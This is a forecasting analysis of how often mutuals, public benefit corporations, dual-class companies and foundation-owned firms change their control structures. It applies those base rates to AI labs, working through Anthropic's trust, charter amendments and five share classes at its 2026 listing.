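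Some of the largest insurers, including MassMutual, New York Life and Northwestern Mutual, were still mutuals after the wave of conversions, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The Feeling Was De-Mutual*.

### Building societies

British building societies use savings to fund mortgages and are owned by their savers and borrowers. They had no practical way to become companies until the Building Societies Act 1986, which came into force in January 1987. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) reports that experts expected at most a handful of the roughly 130 societies to convert. By 2000, ten of the fifteen largest had done so, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them, according to *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies* (Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell).

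Size was the clearest predictor of conversion. The societies said they wanted better access to capital, lighter regulation and more freedom to compete with banks. Cook and colleagues doubted the first reason, because the societies that converted had stronger capital bases than the others and all aimed to reduce their capital ratios afterwards. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, also concluded that market changes had given most societies a choice rather than forcing them to convert.

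Members and managers also had personal financial reasons to favour conversion. Over 150 years the societies had built up reserves of about £16 billion, which members could not withdraw. Conversion let current members share this money, usually as free shares. When Abbey National was preparing to convert in 1989, a judge allowed it to give free shares even to people who had joined in the previous two years, although Parliament had apparently meant to exclude them. Speculators known as carpetbaggers then opened accounts at other societies and campaigned for conversion. Managers could also gain, and the chief executive of Cheltenham & Gloucester stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary.

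Conversion required the support of three-quarters of the savers who voted and a majority of the borrowers, but these rules did not always protect a society whose members wanted the money. In 1999 members of Bradford & Bingley voted for conversion against the board's advice. The vote fell short of the legal threshold, but the board treated the result as an instruction and started the conversion process itself.

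British building societies stopped converting into companies because, from 1997, the remaining societies made new members sign over any windfall from a conversion to charity. No society has converted since 2000, though most of the remaining ones were also too small to become listed companies on their own.

### Stock exchanges

Stock exchanges traditionally belonged to the brokers who traded on them. Stockholm's was the first to demutualise, in 1993. Of the 52 exchanges at a meeting in 1999, 15 had demutualised, 14 had their members' approval to do so, 15 were considering it and eight were not, according to an informal count published by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators.

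Exchanges converted partly because of international competition. *Special Topics in Securities Market Development and Regulation* adds that they wanted money to compete with fast electronic trading systems, and that some governments pushed their national exchanges to convert. A later IOSCO report found that exchanges in emerging markets converted more slowly than those in developed ones.

### Why conversions came in waves

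In all five industries the old form limited how an organisation could raise money. A nonprofit hospital can borrow, but it cannot sell shares. A building society could grow only from its profits and certain kinds of debt. These limits had existed for decades without causing many conversions. Conversions rose sharply when a rule change made them possible, or when a rival converted and could suddenly spend more.

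The first conversions made later ones easier. Lawyers could copy the procedure, and members or managers could see how much they could gain. Converted organisations also bought others that had not yet converted. Abbey National took over the National & Provincial society in 1996. Four of the ten converted societies became part of a bank or another former society instead of listing their own shares.

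Conversions did not always follow soon after a change in the law. Only one building society converted in the first eight years after the 1986 Act took effect, and then seven converted in three years. Hospital conversions rose faster, with The American Prospect reporting that 18 nonprofit hospitals merged with for-profit businesses or were sold to them in 1993, and 176 in 1994. That count includes some mergers that the academic studies would leave out, but differences in definition cannot explain a tenfold rise in one year. States responded by passing the approval laws that Herpfer and colleagues later studied, so the wave of conversions helped create obstacles to later ones.

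A need for capital explains conversions best among hospitals, where the weakest organisations converted. It explains them less well among building societies and life insurers, where conversion often appealed to organisations with a lot of money to share out. A forecaster should therefore look for a shortage of capital and for a large store of value that nobody can yet take out.

### How an average rate misleads

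The fifteen largest building societies had ten conversions in 174 society-years, an average of 5.7% a year. This treats them as a fixed group and ignores mergers between them. The average implies a 16% chance that a society converts within any three years, but no three-year period looked much like that:

| Period | Societies at risk at the start | Converted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | 15 | 1 | 7% |
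| 1992–1994 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 1995–1997 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| 1998–2000 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2001–2003 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A forecast based on the average would have been too high if made in 1992 and far too low if made in 1995. Five of the twelve remaining societies converted in 1997. If each had independently had a 5.7% chance of converting that year, the probability of five or more conversions would have been about 1 in 2,800.

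Forecasters can estimate the conversion rate during a wave, the rate outside one, and the chance of a wave. Before 1995, about 3% of the largest societies converted over a three-year period, compared with 50% during the wave. If a forecaster in a similar industry sees a 20% chance that a wave will start soon, the combined probability of conversion is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3%, or about 12%. If a close rival has just converted and the chance of a wave is now 50%, the combined probability is about 27%.

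Because conversions cluster, forecasts for different organisations also tend to be wrong together. Someone who gives five organisations a 12% chance each of converting should expect that usually none will, but occasionally three or four will.

### What happened after conversion

None of the ten converted building societies is still independent. Six listed on the London Stock Exchange. Abbey National then stayed independent for about fifteen years, and the other five for less than twelve:

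| Society | Listed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds TSB took over the combined bank in 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | Partly nationalised in 2008, with Santander taking over the rest |

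Shiwakoti and colleagues attribute the failures to riskier lending and funding, less capital and, in part, the 2008 financial crisis. But Barclays bought Woolwich and Santander bought Abbey National years before the crisis, and a company with shareholders is easier to buy than a mutual.

Other converted organisations faced the same risk. Bradley recounts that in August 2000 the owner of the Stockholm exchange made a hostile bid for the recently demutualised London Stock Exchange, which fought it off. Herpfer and colleagues report that 57% of converting hospitals were independent of any larger system before conversion and 17% were afterwards.

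The effect on patients is less clear. Healthcare Dive reported that in the *JAMA* study, profit margins rose by 2.2% at converted hospitals and 0.4% at the others, with no change in death rates or in the share of poor patients. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that focusing on a hospital's status "is a distraction". Herpfer and colleagues found larger effects, with converted hospitals spending less on emergency rooms, treating fewer patients on Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes), and receiving worse ratings from patients. Their method better separates the effect of conversion from the financial trouble that came before it, so their results on services deserve more weight.

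Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions*, saw little sign that converted Blue Cross insurers had raised prices faster than medical costs rose. But Dafny (2019), using data from 11 states, found that premiums rose where the converted plan had a large market share, and that its rivals raised theirs too.

### How well the comparison fits AI labs

The case for using these classes is that AI labs face the same two pressures, only more strongly. Labs need more capital than donations can supply, and the value held inside them is enormous. The building societies took 150 years to accumulate £16 billion of reserves, while OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round. Labs also copy each other, as the three licence-and-hire deals of 2024 showed. The hospital studies fit OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control, which failed after two attorneys general with the power to go to court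 objected. The same evidence suggests that the 21 days' notice OpenAI's nonprofit must now give California would do little if the state's attorney general could not go to court.

One argument against applying these base rates to AI labs is that hospitals usually converted because they were failing, whereas investors are competing to put money into the leading labs and may accept terms they would refuse elsewhere. OpenAI raised $122 billion after agreeing to keep nonprofit control. Investors can now buy uncapped shares in the company the OpenAI Foundation controls, so the need for capital is a much weaker reason to remove the Foundation than it was before.

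The people who decide also differ. Building society members could vote themselves a windfall, but the OpenAI Foundation has no such members, and its directors may not legally share out its assets among themselves. This makes it similar to a society that has already promised its reserves to charity. Founders still run several labs, so one person's wishes can matter more than any industry average. A founder who likes the structure could make a change less likely, but a founder could also change it very quickly, as at xAI.

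The choice of industries also biases the rates upwards. These five are well studied because so many of their organizations converted. Most universities and museums are still nonprofits, and a reference class that included them would have a much lower rate.

Hospitals are the better legal comparison for the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company, and they give a three-year probability of about 1%. The largest mutuals are the better financial comparison, and they give about 20%. The labs' own figure of 10% for losing the original controller falls between the two. The older cases therefore give little reason to move far from 10% in quiet times, but good reason to raise the estimate quickly if another lab abandons a similar structure. These cases apply only loosely to Anthropic and most other labs, which have had shareholders from the beginning.

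## Base rates from companies built to limit shareholder power

Anthropic, xAI and most other labs took money from investors while limiting what those investors could decide. Companies in other industries have done the same by writing a public purpose into the charter, giving insiders extra votes or putting a foundation in charge. Such limits usually last longer than three years. Within three years, about 10% of American companies that give insiders extra votes abandon the arrangement, and a similar share get a new owner.

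### Listed public benefit corporations

Laureate Education, which runs universities in several countries, became the first PBC to list on a stock exchange in February 2017. It had become a PBC two years earlier and raised $490 million in the listing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discusses Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*. No other PBC listed for more than three years, and then about a dozen did within 18 months. They included the egg company Vital Farms, the insurer Lemonade and the online-course provider Coursera, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*.

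Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, searched American securities filings for every PBC whose shares had traded publicly by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company with no business of its own:

| Period | Joined | Left | Listed at the end | Company-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 9 |
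| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 16 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 17.5 |
| **Total** | 20 | 3 | 17 | 47.5 |

Dammann counts 19 listed public benefit corporations (PBCs), although the yearly figures add up to 20. Nine went public through an ordinary IPO, five by merging with a listed shell company, and two by listing their existing shares without selling new ones. The other three were already listed when they became PBCs. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* names Veeva Systems and the drugmaker United Therapeutics as the first two major public companies to convert.

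The three companies that left had ended their registration with the securities regulator, which normally happens when a buyer takes a company private or the business fails. None of them gave up its PBC status while remaining listed on the exchange.

The last column totals about 48 company-years, assuming that companies joined and left evenly through each year. Three departures give a rate of 6.3% a year, or a 17% chance within three years. No company dropped the status, and the rule of thumb for zero events gives an upper limit for that rate of 3/48, also about 6.3% a year.

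One of the four labs that began as PBCs, xAI, dropped that status. Adding the four labs' 10.9 lab-years to the listed companies' record gives one case in about 58 company-years, or 1.7% a year. The three-year probability is 5%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 25%. This is a better starting point for Anthropic's PBC status than the 24% from the four labs alone, though it awkwardly combines a private company controlled by one man with a group of listed companies.

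Legal barriers explain little of this stability. Nearly all of the 48 company-years came after Delaware cut the vote required to drop the status to a simple majority in 2020, and only 4 of the 19 charters set a higher threshold. More likely, shareholders see little to gain from dropping it. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, found that, apart from requiring a stated purpose, the form does little to change who holds control. The National Law Review reported that holders of more than 99% of Veeva's capital voted for its conversion, so its investors don't seem to have feared the form. Nine of the 19 companies also had unequal voting shares, which could help founders block a change.

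Dammann warns that if a PBC gives up a lot of profit for its purpose, a hostile buyer could acquire a controlling stake, drop the purpose and resell the company for more. Few buyers could afford to try this with Anthropic. After its first trading day, it was worth about 44 times as much as Veeva, which The Information had named as the next largest listed PBC, at $40 billion. But the size difference also makes earlier listed PBCs a weaker comparison, because their shareholders had less money to gain from changing the rules.

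### How long unequal voting shares last

In a dual-class company, insiders hold shares with more votes than the shares the public can buy. Technology founders now routinely ask for this structure. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The structure ends if the company sells itself or unifies its shares into a single class with one vote each.

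*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) has the longest record, covering 1,151 American dual-class companies from 1971 to 2022, excluding financial firms and utilities. About 350 of them unified their shares into a single class in 9,950 company-years, or 3.5% a year and 10% over three years. Counting only the 224 unifications at companies with enough data before and after the event lowers the annual rate to 2.3%. Shareholders of both classes typically have to approve a unification, so it rarely happens against the insiders' wishes.

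Other researchers measure from the date a company lists. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2020), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that about 20% of dual-class companies unified their share classes within nine years. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that the later published version gives 18%. They also review a study of 1990s listings in which 37 of 253 companies unified within five years.

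These percentages make unification look rarer than it is, because many companies leave the exchange before they get round to it. Cremers and colleagues tracked 450 dual-class companies for nine years after listing, and paired each with a single-class company of similar size and profitability in the same industry:

| Nine years after listing | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into another company | 27% | 36% |
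| Left the exchange in financial distress | 7% | 13% |
| Left for other reasons, typically breaking listing rules | 13% | 11% |
| Still listed | 53% | 40% |

The merger rate among the dual-class companies works out to 4.0% a year. If a fifth of the 450 companies unified their share classes, mostly around the fifth year, then the unification rate among those still listed was about 3.3% a year, close to the 3.5% from the longer record.

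In this sample, extra votes were associated with fewer acquisitions. But Adams and Ferreira describe another study, which covered 142 companies that added a second share class after listing. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies. A founder with a majority of the votes can accept or refuse any offer.

### What predicts unification

Unifications peak roughly three to six years after listing. Cremers and colleagues attribute the later decline to insiders' incentives. Investors usually value a company more highly when it unifies, but insiders benefit only in proportion to the shares they own, and they sell shares over time. On average, the controlling shareholders owned 50% of the equity a year after listing and 37% four years later. The gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity, known as the wedge, grew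 from 16 percentage points after one year to 26 after nine. Companies with a wider wedge were less likely to unify.

By this measure, Anthropic's founders have little reason to give up their votes. Based on the holdings Lichtenberg reports, the seven own about a tenth of the company and control just over half of the votes on most matters, a wedge of at least 40 percentage points.

By contrast, companies that were growing fast or planning to issue more shares unified their share classes more often, presumably because they needed money and investors pay less for shares with few votes. Howell (2010), in *The Dual Class Stock Structure in the United States*, studied 95 companies that unified and found that they issued more equity and took on more debt afterwards. Labs need more capital than almost any company in these samples, but that need may not predict unification while investors are so eager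 to buy. SpaceX's listing raised a record sum even though Musk kept control.

The type of investor seems to matter too. *Multi-Class Shares Around the World* (Kim, Matos and Xu, 2018) found that, across 45 countries, companies with more institutional investors, such as pension funds, were more likely to unify their share classes. The institutions may have pushed for the change, or they may have bought shares in companies they expected to unify.

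A founder's departure as chief executive is a limited signal of lost control, so a forecaster should treat the two as separate events. Kim, Levit and Michaely found that a founder or a member of the controlling family stepped down from top management within two years of a company unifying its share classes in only 15% of cases. Extra votes also do little to keep founders in their jobs. Adams and Ferreira's data on listings since 2000 cover founders who were chief executive when their company listed. At companies still listed seven years later, 75% of these founders still had the job if the company was dual-class, compared with 67% if it was single-class. Among founders who had stepped down, those at dual-class companies had left slightly sooner, after 5.2 years rather than 5.4.

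Some charters contain a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes on a set date or after a set event. The Anthropic founders' special share has an event-based sunset. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American funds, asked the two main US exchanges to require newly listed dual-class companies to adopt sunsets of no more than seven years. Cremers and colleagues thought an age-based sunset should take effect no earlier than six years after listing, because outside shareholders seemed to do at least as well under the dual-class structure until then.

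When a charter sets a date for unification, the average rate no longer applies, and the forecaster only needs to estimate the chance that insiders extend the arrangement or abandon it early. When unification depends on an event, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of that event. For Anthropic's founders, the event is five of the seven leaving the holding company, which is unlikely within three years unless they fall out or agree to leave together.

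*Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* reports that companies adopted more takeover defences after unifying their share classes, so insiders may keep some protection. A question about whether founders lose their extra votes could therefore resolve yes while the company remains hard for an outsider to take over.

### Companies owned by foundations

Nonprofit foundations own or control some large businesses in northern Europe. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* gives the examples of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the engineering company Bosch and the brewer Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a particularly good match for the OpenAI Foundation. It owns just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares, about the same fraction of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation held after the recapitalisation, but has about three-quarters of the votes.

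In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting power to install a new chair and several new directors at Novo Nordisk, after the old board had resisted changing as much as the foundation wanted. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return. A power to appoint directors is more effective when the company's staff and investors expect its holder to use it.

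The main evidence on how long foundation ownership lasts comes from Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation ownership there was much more stable than other ownership structures, and that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015), Thomsen says they live five times longer than other types of companies.

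Part of this difference is probably a selection effect. Founders usually hand a business to a foundation late in life, once it has succeeded, so companies that failed young appear only in the comparison group.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every company has a 10% yearly risk of closing for its first ten years and a 2% risk after that, whoever owns it. The average new company then lasts about 25 years. If founders give companies to foundations only after the tenth year, the average foundation-owned company lasts 60 years, or 2.4 times as long, even though foundation ownership did not reduce its risk of closing. A study can avoid this error by comparing each foundation-owned company, from the day the foundation takes over, with other companies of the same age.

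The research's funding is also a reason for caution. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund it. The funders had an interest in the answer, though that does not make the findings wrong.

Thomsen's factor of five can still give a rough rate. The single-class American companies that Cremers and colleagues used for comparison left the exchange at about 10% a year. If foundation-owned companies last five times as long as companies like these, their rate is about 2% a year. If selection accounts for a factor of 2.4, as in the invented example, the rate is nearer 5%. These rates imply a three-year probability of 6% to 13%. Both rates combine Danish and American data, and they measure how often companies end rather than how often foundations lose control of companies that carry on.

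Danish foundations also have a stronger reason to keep control. Thomsen and colleagues note that the foundations' charters oblige them to own the company for the long run and ensure its survival. A Danish board that gave up control would be going against its foundation's stated purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could in principle argue that giving up control served its mission, though they would have to persuade two attorneys general.

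### Mission promises under pressure from owners

A company's owners can undermine its mission without changing its legal form or share classes. Etsy had weak protection against this. When it went public in 2015, it was a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab awards for social and environmental performance. Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) to keep the label, and it chose to let the certification lapse instead.

 

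Morrison & Foerster's *Capital Markets Embrace a Novel Corporate Form* attributes Etsy's 2017 decision not to become a PBC to several reasons. One was probably the difficulty of converting, which then required a two-thirds vote. Investors had also been pressing for higher profits, and the company had replaced its chief executive that spring. Etsy's certification could not protect its mission from these pressures, because management could simply let it lapse.

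Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker, had stronger rights when the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement created an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. The arrangement lasted two decades without a major public fight. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. A year later, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling in the territories.

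The independent board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking publicly about Gaza. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence.

Ben & Jerry's board used its contractual rights to sue Unilever, which made the dispute public and expensive. Those rights did not stop Unilever from selling part of the business, and the board did not control the managers who carried out its policies. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position on both points, since it appoints the company's directors and must approve any sale of material assets in writing. DeepMind is in a weaker position than Ben & Jerry's was, because Google never agreed to the independent legal structure that DeepMind's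 managers wanted.

Two well-known disputes cannot give a base rate, because companies that quietly kept their promises attract less attention. The disputes do suggest looking at what the protected body can veto, since a right to define the mission is much weaker than a right to choose the people who carry it out.

### Choosing a rate for each kind of lab

| Class | Event | Rate per year | Three-year probability |
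|---|---|---|---|
| Listed PBCs, 2017–2023 | Drops PBC status | 0%, upper limit about 6% | 0%, upper limit about 17% |
| Listed PBCs and PBC labs together | Drops PBC status | 1.7% | 5% |
| Listed PBCs, 2017–2023 | Leaves the exchange | 6.3% | 17% |
| US dual-class companies, 1971–2022 | Unifies its shares | 3.5% | 10% |
| US dual-class companies, first nine years after listing | Merges into another company | 4.0% | 11% |
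| Danish foundation-owned companies | Company ends (rough estimate) | 2–5% | 6–13% |

Foundation-owned companies are the closest match for a trust-controlled lab such as Anthropic. Like a foundation, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no owners who could profit from selling its power. But it has existed only since 2023 and owns no economic stake in the company, so the upper end of the range, about 13% over three years, is the safer starting point. That is close to the 10% from the labs' own record. Anthropic's PBC status needs a separate estimate, starting from 5%. The founders' extra votes also need their own estimate, and 10% is probably too high because the founders' voting power far exceeds their economic stake.

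OpenAI belongs nearer the lower end because a foundation controls it. The Danish companies suggest about 6% over three years, and the nonprofit hospitals, whose conversions state officials could often block, suggest 1% to 2%. The hospitals are closer to OpenAI's legal position, but the Danish foundations better match its finances because they too control companies with outside shareholders. A starting estimate of 3% or 4% gives weight to both.

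Dual-class companies are the natural comparison for a founder-controlled lab. Their structures end at a combined rate of 7.5% a year, either because the company unifies its share classes or because it merges, which gives a 20% chance of ending within three years. Most of the companies behind the merger rate were small, though. The typical dual-class company in the matched sample had assets of about $165 million around the time it listed. Hardly anyone could buy SpaceX, xAI's parent, so the 10% three-year chance of unification alone is more relevant to it, and even unification requires Musk's consent. Thinking Machines is small enough for a larger company to buy. It is also still private, so Murati has to renegotiate with investors at each funding round, and the rates for listed companies may be too low for her.

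## Reading a charter for who must consent: Anthropic as the worked example

The labs' record and the Danish foundations suggest that a body like Anthropic's trust has a roughly 10% to 13% chance of losing control within three years. A forecaster can improve on these rates by working out whose agreement a change would need, most of which is set out in the company's legal documents. Anthropic's documents are good practice because the company has rewritten them several times since 2021 and published many of them in October 2026.

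### Where to find the rules

The main document is the certificate of incorporation, or charter. Delaware sells copies to anyone, and one outsider paid $60 for Anthropic's. Comparing it with older versions shows what the owners wanted to change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Anthropic has therefore already changed its purpose clause once, although hardly anyone would call that abandoning its mission.

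A charter often depends on private agreements. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examined the certificate that Anthropic amended in September 2026. The certificate took its definition of "Founders" from a voting agreement that outsiders could not see. The agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was also private. Four days before Anthropic's public filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque.

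The filing made many of these agreements public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits. The charters and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5, and the trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The prospectus only summarises these documents, so a forecaster should check any important clause in the exhibit itself.

A forecasting question about Anthropic's "founders" should name them. According to Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*), the filing leaves Mann out of the group that holds the founders' votes, although Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Popular AI (2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*) lists the group's members as Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and the siblings Dario and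 Daniela Amodei.

### The trust as designed in 2023

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the original design. The trust has five voting trustees and holds a special class of shares, Class T stock. At first this stock elected one of the company's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money.

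Under the certificate, the last step, which would give the trust its majority, was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Because the eight months ran from the board's determination rather than from the fundraising itself, the directors had some influence over the date. The board later grew to seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

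The company chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have appointed their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve renewable one-year terms. They can ask the company for information, which it may withhold in some cases, such as to keep customers' data confidential. They also get advance notice of certain major decisions. One early version of the certificate gave them five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, which left time to object but little time to investigate.

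The LTBT is a purpose trust, so the trustees manage it to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave, but this one has none. Instead, the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make an important change to the trust:

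- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders approves it, without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers called the supermajority vote "a kind of failsafe" to protect stockholders from the trustees. They wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time but did not give the percentages.

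### Stein-Perlman's objection and the missing percentages

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the trust's power depended on how many stockholders had to agree to overrule the trustees. Anthropic had said only that it would take "sufficiently large supermajorities". Amazon and Google had invested heavily, and as far as outsiders knew, a few big investors might have had enough votes to abolish the trust if they disliked what it did.

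Stein-Perlman then ordered the certificate from Delaware and published his findings in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Changing the trust's rights in the certificate required approval from a "Transfer Approval Threshold" of stockholders and from 75% of the board, or four directors on a five-seat board. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its directors would have to vote for the change. This protected the certificate well, but Stein-Perlman noted that it did not necessarily protect the private trust agreement.

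The two thresholds that have since circulated, 75% and 85%, appear to be the same rule at different dates. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written reference page, gives 75% of the voting power as one of two routes up to November 2025. From late 2025 the figure was 85%, which fits the lawyers' account of a rising supermajority.

| Period | What it took to override the trustees |
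|---|---|
| September 2023 to November 2025 | 75% of the voting stock, or separate approval by founders and groups of preferred investors |
| From November 2025 | 85% of the voting stock, or 75% of founders' shares plus 50% of Series A preferred shares plus 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| September 2026 certificate | No override; converting Class T needs the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes |

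Preferred shares are the kind venture investors usually buy, and Series A was Anthropic's first funding round. On the route through separate groups, holders of just over a quarter of the founders' shares could block an override by refusing. On the other route, anyone with more than 15% of the voting stock could.

The figures address part of Stein-Perlman's objection. An 85% vote is hard to assemble, and Amazon and Google can't contribute to it because they hold non-voting stock. Stein-Perlman tentatively came to think the threshold was reasonable. But he was right that an override existed and that nobody could judge the trust's independence without the figures.

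The September 2026 change is harder to interpret. loops found nothing in the new certificate that would let shareholders overrule the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That is quite likely, because the lawyers wrote in 2023 that the certificate and the trust agreement used the same amendment procedures. The missing clause is therefore weak evidence that shareholders gave up their override, since it may be in the trust agreement instead.

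### A majority of seats and a majority of votes

The right to elect most of the directors gives a trust less control if those seats are empty or the board needs more than a simple majority to act. Anthropic's trust has faced both problems.

Earlier certificates required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. The trust's planned majority of three directors out of five is only 60%, so on those matters it would have needed a fourth director's vote or the approval of the investors' director. loops found that the September 2026 certificate no longer contained this rule, although the investors' private agreement with the company probably still gave their director some powers.

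The vacancy came in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had chosen, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi by preferred investors). Under the certificate, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could therefore outvote the trust's three. The seat was still vacant in early October.

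The trustees' own seats have also stood empty. In 2024 Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had not replaced two trustees who had left, one of them Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Turnover was high again in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined. By October he was no longer among the trustees that Lichtenberg listed, who were:

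- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

One seat was empty. When Stubbs joined, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

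One vacancy is weak evidence. The trust also had empty seats in 2024 and later gained its majority. But vacancies are worth checking when the board is about to vote on the structure itself, because the outcome then depends more on the people who can vote than on the number of seats that formally exist.

### The signs before the listing

Anthropic's 2026 listing gave outsiders several months of notice, and the details came out in stages:

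| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for a listing | It may sell shares to the public |
| August | Press report on founder voting shares | The founders may gain extra votes, and the trust is to keep its board majority |
| 17 September | Anthropic merges 1,000 Class T shares into one | The company is tidying up its share classes |
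| 25 September | Press reports of a shareholder vote | The founders are to get 50.1% of general votes |
| 28 September | Reuters describes a draft prospectus | How the founders will hold their votes, and what ends them |
| 26 October | Anthropic files publicly | The full set of share classes and the contracts behind them |
| 19 November | The shares start trading | The new structure is in force |

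In its June announcement, Anthropic (2026) made no commitments. It said the filing gave it "the option to go public" and did not mention voting rights. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* summarised a more informative August report by The Information, which said that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. A founder with so small a stake could not control a listed company through ordinary shares, so extra votes were the natural solution.

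The Information published *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* in late September. The founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company, have a similar arrangement. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) repeated the 50.1% figure. An attentive outsider therefore had about three months' notice that Anthropic's founders might get more votes and about eight weeks' notice of how many.

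None of these reports suggested that Anthropic would abolish the trust, and the August report correctly said the company planned to keep it. OpenAI abandoned its December 2024 plan, but Anthropic's went through because nobody with the legal power to object had a strong reason to. The investors wanted the listing, and the trustees were keeping their board majority.

The certificate Anthropic filed in September was temporary. loops predicted on 7 October that the company would amend it again just before the listing closed, and it did. A long-term forecast based on the September version would have relied on a charter that lasted about two months. Companies preparing to list usually publish the charter that will apply afterwards, so it is best to read that one.

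### The five share classes

The public filing describes five classes of common stock. Anthropic itself called the structure "novel" on the cover.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
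| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

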